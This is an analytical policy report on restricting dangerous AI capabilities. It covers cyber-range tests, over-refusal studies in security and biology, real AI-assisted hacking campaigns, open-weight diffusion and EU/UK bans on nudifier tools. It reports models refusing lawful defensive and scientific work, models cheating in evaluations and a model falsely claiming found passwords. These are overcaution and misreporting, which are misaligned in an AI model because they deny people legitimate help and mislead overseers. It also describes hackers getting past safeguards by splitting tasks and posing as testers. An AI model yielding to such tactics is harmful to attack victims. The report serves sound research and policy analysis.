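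AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The newer model's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, far less than a company would pay a security tester for two days' work.

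The conditions were easier than a real attacker would face. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and the network ran automatic protection software but had no security staff to detect and remove intruders. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that one important Windows protection was off, and that a setup error let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore warned that the results do not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

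But the tests could also understate the danger. The model might do better with a larger budget or a skilled person guiding it. Haigh also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. A hospital with old equipment and nobody monitoring its network at night could be an easier target than Zero Energy.

AISI did not measure uplift, because it did not compare human attackers working with and without the models. If a skilled team could have broken in within a week anyway, the model would mainly save them time and money. It would make a much bigger difference to a criminal who could never have broken in without it. A government deciding whether to restrict the model needs to know how many attackers of each kind there are, which a test on a simulated network cannot show.

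Success on one network also does not guarantee success elsewhere. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' security abilities, had GPT-6 Astra look for unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the most difficult category.

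### Lawful requests refused

Switching the safeguards back on makes a model less useful to attackers, but it can also hinder defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,390 requests that students made to AI models while defending live computer systems against professional attackers in an American competition. Every request was lawful, yet the models refused or gave only vague help with 12.2 per cent. They never refused requests to read system logs, but they refused 34 per cent of requests to analyse malicious software and 44 per cent of requests to make systems harder to attack.

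The models refused 22 per cent of students' requests that mentioned authorisation and 12 per cent of those that did not. To test whether this was because students mentioned authorisation mainly when asking for something risky, Campbell and colleagues removed the mention from the requests that included it and tried again. The refusal rate fell to 14 per cent. The models may have learned to refuse more often when a user claims authorisation, because people trying to trick them often make that claim.

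All three models in that study date from 2024, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The difficulty remains, though, because defenders and attackers often need the same help. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that refusal rules can block harmless defensive work and still let through an attacker who hides his purpose.

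In biology, how often models refuse harmless requests depends heavily on what is asked. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) tested 52 models on 398 risky questions and 144 harmless ones, some of them deliberately close to the boundary between the two. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless questions. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on requests for help with designing proteins. The models refused an average of 20 per cent of the harmless requests, although these concerned ordinary human proteins.

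The table compares five models from the first half of 2026. The general biology figures come from Marshall and colleagues, and the protein design figures come from Weidener and colleagues.

| Model | Risky general biology refused | Harmless general biology refused | Harmless protein design refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 23.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 21.3% | 76.6% |
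| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 2–5% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | About 2% or less | 57.9% |
| Kimi K2.6 | Under 30% | About 2% or less | 91.5% |

GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 look permissive in one study and very strict in the other. One likely reason is that Marshall and colleagues' harmless questions were mostly short and conceptual, while Weidener and colleagues asked for detailed design work. Weidener and colleagues also accessed many models through other companies' services and counted a block by those services as a refusal. A regulator who set a maximum refusal rate would therefore have to specify the questions and how the model is accessed, or a company could pass one test and fail the other with the same model.

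Stricter refusals do not always make a model safer. Weidener and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 refused 33 per cent of harmless protein requests, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused 77 per cent. Both models refused every request in the riskiest group, which involved toxins and the most tightly controlled organisms, so the newer model's strictness added no protection there. In a middle group, which included the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, refusals rose only from 92 to 96 per cent. The requests in the two riskier groups also described legitimate research, so some of the refusals counted as successes would have stopped scientists too.

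The trade-off between preventing misuse and serving lawful users can improve. When Marshall and colleagues retested Gemini 3.1 Pro a few weeks later, it refused 74 per cent of the risky questions, up from 46 per cent, while its treatment of harmless questions hardly changed. *BioFirewall* (2026) also reports a promising result. Its filter for plans to write genomes refused none of 288 legitimate plans. The true rate of wrongful refusals could still be up to about 1 per cent, and the plans followed fixed templates, so real scientists who describe their work in their own words could fare worse.

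Even a low rate of wrongful refusals can disrupt a researcher who uses AI to run a long series of tasks. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step can stop the whole process. If a project has ten steps and the model wrongly refuses 2 per cent of requests, the chance of at least one refusal is about 18 per cent, assuming the errors are independent. If it wrongly refuses 20 per cent, the chance rises to about 89 per cent. Software running unattended may stop where a person could rephrase the request.

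### When misuse is rare

Suppose people send a provider a million biology questions in a month, and 100 of them come from people planning harm. The provider's filter catches 95 per cent of the harmful questions and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of the innocent ones. It therefore stops 95 harmful questions and blocks 9,999 of the 999,900 innocent ones, or about 105 innocent questions for each harmful one.

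This happens because innocent questions far outnumber harmful ones, so even a small percentage of the innocent ones is a large number. The base rate is the proportion of questions that are harmful before any filtering. The table shows how the result changes with the base rate and the filter's error rate, for a filter that catches 95 per cent of harmful questions.

| Harmful questions per million | Innocent questions wrongly blocked | Harmful questions stopped | Innocent questions blocked | Innocent blocked per harmful stopped |
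|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 11 |
| 100 | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 105 |
| 100 | 20% | 95 | 199,980 | 2,105 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 1 |

Blocking 105 innocent questions to stop one harmful one may still be worthwhile, because most people with innocent questions lose a few minutes, while answering the harmful one might have contributed to an attack that killed thousands. Anderljung and Hazell's formula therefore includes the size of each harm and benefit as well as the number of people affected.

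The arithmetic matters much more if a block has consequences for the person who asked. If the provider reported every blocked question to the police, more than 99 in 100 reports would concern innocent people. Suppose a human reviewer first checked each question, cleared 99 per cent of the innocent people and reported 95 per cent of the wrongdoers. The police would then receive about 190 reports, roughly half of them justified. But the reviewer would have read about 10,000 innocent people's questions, including some they would not want a stranger to see.

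A provider can also change which users a strict filter checks. Marshall and colleagues propose letting verified scientists ask dual-use questions while keeping the most dangerous answers from nearly everyone. This takes many innocent people out of the group being checked. Applying a strict filter only to accounts that have already behaved suspiciously has a similar effect (see the last row of the table), because a larger share of those users may be planning harm.

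The 95 per cent catch rate in the example is probably too high, because a wrongdoer can rephrase his request or switch models. If each attempt has an independent 5 per cent chance of success, asking 20 times gives him about a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. Marshall and colleagues found that one permissive model, DeepSeek-V3.1, answered 379 of their 398 risky questions. A person can therefore avoid a refusal easily, but how much he would gain is unclear because they did not check whether the answers were correct.

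### Intentions, deterrence and rare disasters

Hong and colleagues paid students to learn laboratory work, and nothing suggests that any of the students wanted to hurt people. A terrorist might persist for years where a student gave up after eight weeks, or might lose interest after the first failed experiment. Uplift trials measure what people can do when given a goal, but not how many people would choose that goal, which is the most important figure in the base-rate calculation.

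Deterrence is as hard to test. Some people might abandon a crime when a model refuses to help, or never ask because they know the provider keeps records. But a researcher cannot ethically recruit people who are planning a poisoning and give half of them a model that will help. Students playing the role are a poor substitute because they have no reason to fear the police.

No realistic trial can measure the risk of very rare disasters. Suppose an amateur's chance of making a deadly virus is one in 100,000 without AI and two in 100,000 with it. That increase could matter enormously if enough people tried, but a trial would need more than two million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Researchers can measure the more common steps that lead to a disaster, as Hong and colleagues did, but someone still has to estimate how likely a person is to complete all of them.

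The results also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published results on models from the previous summer, which companies had already replaced. AISI estimates the length of security tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated this length was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, models would handle tasks almost six times as long after a year.

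Evidence that a model can do something stays valid longer than evidence that it can't. If a downloadable model has broken into a network, it will still be able to attack a similar one next year. A failure may only mean that the testers gave the model too little computing time, and AISI found that raising such limits changes the measured ability. Successes need checking too, because AISI found models cheating in all its security evaluations.

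Tests of closed models can give governments some warning about downloadable ones. AISI found that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on security tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. It cautioned that this result does not predict whether open models will match closed models' more recent jumps in ability.

Refusal rates can change even faster than abilities, because a company can adjust its safeguards without releasing a new model. GPT-5.5's refusal rate on Marshall and colleagues' risky questions fell from 67 to 52 per cent within weeks. A government that judged the safeguards adequate from the first figure would have been assessing a version that customers no longer used.

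## What the use of released models shows

AI companies and security firms sometimes catch spies and extortionists using AI, which provides evidence about people whom researchers could not recruit for an experiment. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The hackers got past the model's safeguards by dividing the attack into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, although it sometimes claimed to have found passwords that did not work.

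The company could see this because the hackers were using its servers. It closed their accounts and warned the victims. When hackers run a model themselves, the evidence usually has to come from the networks they attack or from files they leave behind.

### Hacking with DeepSeek

Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a larger campaign that the American security firm CrowdStrike uncovered in October 2026. A Chinese-linked espionage group, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, attacked more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The group used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model hacking tools and divides the work among several AI agents. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important points, while the model selected which commands to run.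 The model usually came from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights.

It is less clear how many of the attacks succeeded. CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had been active inside nine organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that the firm gave the news site CyberScoop a figure of about 140, which includes organisations where it was only moderately confident that the attack had worked. An official who used the larger figure to estimate the harm AI causes would get a result about 15 times as high as one based on the confirmed cases.

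AI mostly made the group faster. A CrowdStrike executive told CyberScoop that a hacker at a keyboard typically sends up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could send more than 1,500. The techniques were familiar, and some relied on the victims' carelessness. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator gave the AI a file from 2022 containing keys to the mail server. The AI used them to read people's mail, and they still worked because the staff had not replaced them.

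Cutting the group off from DeepSeek might not have stopped it. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the program's documentation suggests it can also connect to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But those models' safeguards would have been an obstacle. In NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*, the Taiwanese research firm TeamT5 says Chinese hackers like DeepSeek because it is cheap and fairly powerful and has weak safeguards, while Western models take much more effort to get around. Still, one group used Claude Code to move around inside a Taiwanese technology company's systems. TeamT5 had seen no attacks using Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model that it thought was too expensive for hackers to run.

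So safeguards and prices seem to influence which model attackers choose, even if neither stops them. The same evidence weakens the case for restricting only the most advanced models, since these hackers did their damage with less capable ones. How they got access to DeepSeek also matters. If they paid to use it on a company's servers, that company could have noticed the attacks and closed the account, but nobody could have done so if they ran a downloaded copy.

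Attacks of this kind seem to be growing quickly. CrowdStrike saw about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, before the month was over. It also counted 89 per cent more attacks by AI-using adversaries in 2025 than in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike*. Both figures would rise if existing criminals switched to AI, or if CrowdStrike got better at recognising it. TeamT5 found that state-linked groups more than doubled their attacks after they started delegating work to AI. This is better evidence because it compares the groups with their own past, but a group that got more money and staff might both adopt AI and attack more people.

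Security firms also sell protection against these attacks, and they see only part of what happens. CrowdStrike could read the group's instructions to the AI because it recovered the transcripts. A more careful group might have left only the traces of an ordinary break-in. Documented misuse therefore probably comes disproportionately from careless attackers. If nobody has reported misuse of a particular model, such misuse may be rare or just undetected.

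### What defenders found and fixed

By May 2026, Anthropic had given Claude Mythos Preview to roughly 50 partners, most of which had each found hundreds of serious flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Mozilla's figure is especially useful because it counts repairs and compares two models on the same product, though Mozilla may have searched harder the second time.

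Anthropic also used Mythos Preview and other Claude models to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. The table gives the totals that Anthropic (2026) published on 2 November.

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| The models flagged a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm checked it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed that it was real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
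| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

More than 3,000 of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. Some confirmed findings are duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because the company had stopped counting duplicate reports.

Maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of the flaws reported to them. Many of the reports were recent, and Anthropic may not know about every repair. But several maintainers had already told the company in May they were short of time, and some had asked it to send reports more slowly. Businesses using the less capable, publicly available Claude Opus 4.7 patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, largely because they were repairing their own code. Paying volunteers to fix the flaws AI has found may therefore protect the public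 more than giving a restricted model to a few more partners.

Outsiders have questioned Anthropic's figures. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained in June that hardly any of the flaws had been patched and that the company was withholding details and asking for trust. Some secrecy is justified because a description of an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding, so anyone can later check that the details it releases match what it originally recorded. But the fingerprint cannot show how serious a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Claude's and the maintainers' ratings of the same flaws. Claude put 91.5 per cent in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells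 information about software flaws, but the comparison uses Anthropic's published data.

All these figures measure how useful the model was, not how useful the restriction was. The partners could have found the same flaws if Anthropic had released the model to everyone. Anthropic restricted it so that attackers would not find them first, but any attacks this prevented would leave no record. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 126 published flaws from Project Glasswing, only one of which attackers were known to have exploited. The restriction may have given defenders enough time, or attackers may have had easier flaws to use. For all flaws found with AI's help, the figure was 14 out of 1,061, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. That is about the usual rate, but CyberScoop cautions that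 it is too early to expect the pattern to last, since Glasswing only began in April.

A better test would compare later break-ins at the partners with those at similar companies that did not have the model. This comparison would still be difficult, because Anthropic chose partners that build or maintain critical software, and many of them already had unusually good security teams.

### How long the head start lasts

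Withholding a model is most useful until people can download an equally capable one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that this delay was four to seven months on security tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave a delay of six to seven months in October.

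Open-weight models are somewhat closer to closed models in general ability. Epoch AI estimated in May that they were four months behind, and Mozilla estimated about 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In December the engineer Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had matched on its release a closed model that came out 64 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* (2026).

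These estimates may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to questions they have seen. CAISI, a US government body that tests AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for security work at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The gap could also widen if developers weaken their models before releasing them. The Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson found in November that Tencent and Moonshot had done this by reducing their newest models' hacking abilities.

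Many people also cannot run the best model they can download. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. An amateur with one chip has to use a much weaker model, so the delay is longer for him than for an intelligence agency. He could rent a large model on someone else's servers, but their owner might notice what he is doing. Renting can be cheap. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its simulated break-ins cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

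If the delay is about six months, the head start that began with Mythos Preview in April 2026 would have been running out by October. Six months helps Mozilla, which can send its users a new browser within weeks, much more than it helps a hospital with scanners that the manufacturer no longer updates. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued in June that it was too late to keep such abilities from attackers. That is a good argument against a permanent restriction, but it does not show that a few months' delay is worthless. It means that a government should review a restriction when an equally capable open-weight model appears, because after that the restriction mainly inconveniences people who obey the law.

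Open-weight models also make publishing security fixes riskier. An attacker can learn from a published fix where the flaw was, often before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. Maintainers therefore need to get updates to users quickly, or a patch may temporarily put users in more danger.

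### Adapting or holding on to control

Capabilities also spread because training a model of a given quality keeps getting cheaper. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, give the example of GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train in 2020. Two years later, another company offered to train a model of the same quality for a tenth of that. If a government keeps restricting every model above a fixed level of ability, it will eventually have to police small firms and perhaps individuals. Bernardi and colleagues think this would be impractical and undesirable.

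Some researchers want governments to put more effort into what they call adaptation, which means reducing the harm people can do once they have a capability. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff so that he can steal secret files. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise his emails, and limit who can open the files. It can also leave false documents on its servers, so that what he steals is less useful. These measures don't restrict the use of AI to write honest emails.

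Bernardi and colleagues intend adaptation to complement restrictions, and the Glasswing figures suggest why defenders may need both. Withholding the model gave maintainers time, but they also needed more people to make the repairs.

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) starts from the same trend and argues for acting before it goes much further. Governments may one day want to stop the development of AI that could cause a catastrophe, and Barnett thinks they could lose the ability to do so without noticing. Training an advanced model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, mostly in a few large data centres that inspectors can find, but running the finished model takes only a few chips. Models are also easy to copy, so a country could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous one.

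How long governments have depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips to train today, the number needed would fall to about ten in a little over six years at the slower rate, or in less than two at the faster rate. Inspectors could hardly watch every group of chips large enough to train it by then.

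The full system Barnett describes would be much more intrusive than any rule about one model. Governments would move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, ban training above a set amount of computing, and restrict research that makes such a ban easier to evade. They might also regularly interview AI researchers about their work. For now, Barnett asks governments only to take less demanding steps that would keep this system possible.

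The choice between these approaches depends on whether people can adapt to the harm in time. Companies can repair software and restore stolen data from backups, so adaptation can limit much of the harm from hacking. Relying on adaptation would be less reassuring if the first serious misuse of a model might start a pandemic. Barnett's argument is strongest for models that pose this risk and gives little reason to restrict a model that helps people write scam emails.

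### What enforcement costs in privacy

A provider that wants to give a capability to some people and not others has to tell them apart. Suppose a chemistry model can design nerve agents, and the provider wants only antidote researchers to use that ability. It must check who the researchers are and watch what they do, in case one is planning a poisoning. It must also examine everyone else's questions for attempts to get around the block. If the developer had removed the ability in training, a student could use the model without giving her name, and nobody would need to read her questions. But the antidote researchers would lose a useful tool. Restricting access can therefore preserve more lawful uses than removing a capability does, but it intrudes more on privacy.

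Identity checks are part of that burden. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists user screening among developers' defences against misuse and gives Anthropic's identity checks as an example. Anthropic automatically blocks fewer requests from approved security professionals, who give up some anonymity in exchange for a more useful model. Identity documents can also leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' government identity documents through a contractor. The users had submitted the photographs to settle disputes about their age.

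Stored conversations can be used for purposes unrelated to misuse. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. OpenAI objected that this violated its users' privacy. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September. If a government makes providers store prompts to help catch hackers, lawyers in unrelated cases may ask for those prompts.

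Some providers also report users to the police. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its systems send conversations to human reviewers when a user seems to be planning to hurt others, and that the reviewers may contact the police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The company did not report users at risk of harming themselves, out of respect for their privacy.

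OpenAI's threshold for reporting users to the police drew criticism after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account the previous June but had not told the police, because it did not see a credible and imminent threat. A report might have saved lives. But if OpenAI reported everyone whose conversations were similarly worrying, the police would also visit people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and one case isn't enough to estimate how many.

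Providers can reduce these intrusions on privacy without giving up all monitoring. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups conversations by topic and gives staff summaries with personal details removed. Staff can notice a new kind of scam this way without reading individual conversations, although they need more information to stop a particular scammer. A professional body could also give a certified security tester a digital token that proves her qualification without revealing her name. The AI company could still block the token if somebody misused it. The EU's digital identity wallet similarly lets people prove a single fact, such as being over 18.

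Investigators can also look for attacks instead of reading what everyone asks an AI model. CrowdStrike found Vapor Panda's campaign by studying break-ins and the group's tools. This usually catches attackers later than a provider could, but investigators mostly watch the attackers and the organisations that want protection.

Open weights let a lawful user run the full model on her own machine and keep her questions private. But if the government later decides that only approved people may run the model, there is no provider to check who is using it. Barnett thinks that controlling the use of a catastrophically dangerous model could require monitoring even small groups of chips. If the model runs on a laptop, the police might have to search people's homes. Privacy is therefore a good reason to support open weights for most models, but also a reason to oppose publishing one so dangerous that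 the government would later search people's computers for it.

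## Bans on AI tools that make sexual images without consent

Enforcing a restriction on AI usually reduces users' privacy, but a ban on tools that undress people in photographs mainly protects privacy. These tools, often called nudifiers, turn an ordinary portrait into a realistic nude of the person in it. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes services that ask only for an email address and create the first few pictures for free. The EU has banned nudifiers since 2 December 2026. In April, the UK passed a law making it a crime to make or supply them.

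### How the ban joined the AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, lists practices that the EU forbids because it considers their risks unacceptable. The first bans took effect in February 2025. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* (2025) gives examples such as social scoring, indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Several bans have exceptions. For example, police can get permission to use live facial recognition to look for a terrorist, but not a shoplifter. Most of the original bans protect people from governments, employers and companies, while the new ban on AI tools that make sexual images without consent also covers what ordinary customers do to each other.

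The EU's ban followed a scandal in early 2026, when users of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, made sexual images of huge numbers of real people, including children. Regulators in Brussels, Ireland and the UK opened investigations. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, thought the European Commission lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to deal with the problem. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), he decided to target the technology instead of reprimanding platforms. Lawmakers added the ban to the "AI omnibus", a package meant to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it.

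EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects to this shortcut. The AI Act already let the Commission propose new prohibitions every year, and the groups think that route would have allowed proper consultation with the people affected. Sex workers, for example, might have explained how filters against sexual images affect their work. The complaint about how lawmakers wrote the ban is fair, but it doesn't justify leaving nudifiers on sale. AlgorithmWatch, which signed the paper, had welcomed the ban two months earlier, provided it spared legitimate uses (Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, 2026, *Addition to the AI Act*).

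### Purpose, safeguards and consent

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) covers AI systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio depicting an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without their consent. A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material, regardless of consent.

A provider may not offer an AI system in the EU if the system's intended purpose is to make sexual images of people without their consent. A general image generator is also illegal if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it without significant technical changes, and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate steps to prevent this. These rules limit access and use, but developers may still build models that are technically able to make the images.

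Possible safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and watching for abuse. These safeguards must keep up with the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also correct misuse they observe or people report. OpenAI and Google already block requests for nudes of real people, though Köver notes that users can get around the blocks. One elaborate workaround should not make a whole system illegal, but the provider needs to respond if anyone can reproduce the result by copying a request from a forum.

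The ban also applies to "deployers" who use a system for the purpose of making this material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities, so a boy who makes a nude of a classmate at home may fall outside the ban, though he can still be punished under other laws. The Journal (2026) reports that the ban applies to anyone who uses the apps for this purpose, but this may overstate its scope.

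Consent must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the making of the particular sexual image. A woman who posts a holiday photograph, for example, has not consented to someone making a nude version of it. A service intended for intimate images needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the people shown.

A person can be identifiable by her name, location or online identifiers as well as her face, according to *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026). The picture must show her credibly, but the setting can be absurd, so a realistic nude of a real woman on the moon would count. The table applies these rules to some likely cases.

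| Case | Position under the EU ban |
|---|---|
| A website advertises that it will undress anyone in a photograph | Illegal because of its purpose |
| A general image generator does the same on a simple request | Illegal until the provider adds adequate safeguards |
| A user gets past good safeguards with a new trick | The provider can stay on the market but must respond when it learns of the trick |
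| A programmer strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and publishes the result | The programmer is responsible for the new version |
| An app makes nudes only of adults who have shown that they consent | Legal |
| A magazine prints an AI-made cartoon of a naked minister | Outside the ban, because it is not realistic |
| Someone makes a realistic picture of a politician in lingerie | Outside the ban if it shows no intimate parts or sexual activity |

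Fines can reach 35 million euros or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with turnover above 500 million euros.

According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission also published draft guidelines on the ban and invited comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore had to comply before they had final guidance on what counts as an adequate safeguard. Even the final guidelines may not settle this, since the European Commission (2025) said that its earlier guidelines on Article 5 were not binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority.

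### How many people are affected

Supporters of the ban often cite two percentages. The European Parliament says that up to 95 per cent of deepfakes online are non-consensual pornography and that 99 per cent of deepfake pornography targets women. Cnews.cz's *EU tvrdě zaklekla na svlékací aplikace* (2026) attributes these figures to the United Nations. Soares makes a different claim, that 98 per cent of AI pornographic videos are non-consensual.

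The figures resemble those in two industry reports. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and classed 96 per cent as non-consensual pornography. In 2023 Security Hero, a company that reviews identity protection services, examined 95,820 videos and reported that 98 per cent of deepfake videos were pornographic and that 99 per cent of the people targeted in those were women. Both companies counted videos, many of them of entertainers, while nudifiers mostly make still pictures of anyone. The companies also searched pornography sites, which would raise the pornographic share.

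The percentage of AI-generated videos that are pornographic is poor evidence of how much harm the pornographic ones do. If people made ten million parody videos of politicians, that percentage would fall sharply, but the harm to victims would be the same.

A study of politicians gives a better idea of how likely individuals are to be targeted. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They linked 50 members to such material, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the parliament.

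That total combines different kinds of exposure, and some members appear in more than one group. Eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. That is about one in 35 of the women. The researchers found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifier next to a politician's portrait or biography. For 37 members, a search still returned a result with their name, but the material might have been deleted or never have existed, because some sites use famous names to attract visitors. The search could also miss pictures shared in private chats, so eight is a minimum. Politicians are unusually visible, so we can infer little from these results about how often this happens to schoolgirls.

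Entrevue reports that people have downloaded deepfake pornography apps hundreds of millions of times and have used Grok to make millions of sexual images without consent, but it cites no study for either number. Nobody has a reliable count of victims. A government can justify banning a tool with almost no lawful use without such a count, because there is so little benefit to weigh against the harm.

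### The British offences

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a tool made for creating child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The tool can be a program, a file or an online service, and the offence also covers British citizens and companies that act abroad. The images themselves, including those made with AI, were already illegal, a government spokesperson told PoliticsHome.

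People charged with possession have a defence if someone sent them the tool without being asked and they did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or if they had no reason to suspect what it was. Other defences protect criminal investigators, the security services and staff of the online safety regulator, Ofcom. Someone who keeps such a tool but never uses it would still be guilty. The case for punishment is much stronger here than for most possession offences, since a tool made only for this purpose is like the poison in Mill's example, which people buy only to commit murder.

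The act treats tools for making nudes of adults differently. In *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies* (Hanson and Levitt, 2026), two ministers describe the proposed offence, which covers making, adapting or supplying a nudification tool but not possessing one. British law already made it an offence to create an intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one, so a user who does either can still be prosecuted.

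The act became law on 29 April 2026, but DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) reports that only some provisions took effect on 29 June. In late August, the official text still marked the offences on child abuse image tools as not in force. Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots* (2026) covers the finished act, which kept the offence on nudification tools.

The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), a memorandum on human rights, defends that offence. Liability is strict, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant wanted anyone to use the tool without consent. They must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant made or supplied the tool, and establish that a reasonable person would think this was done for use in generating intimate images. The defendant can avoid conviction by proving that he or she took all reasonable steps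 to prevent non-consensual images.

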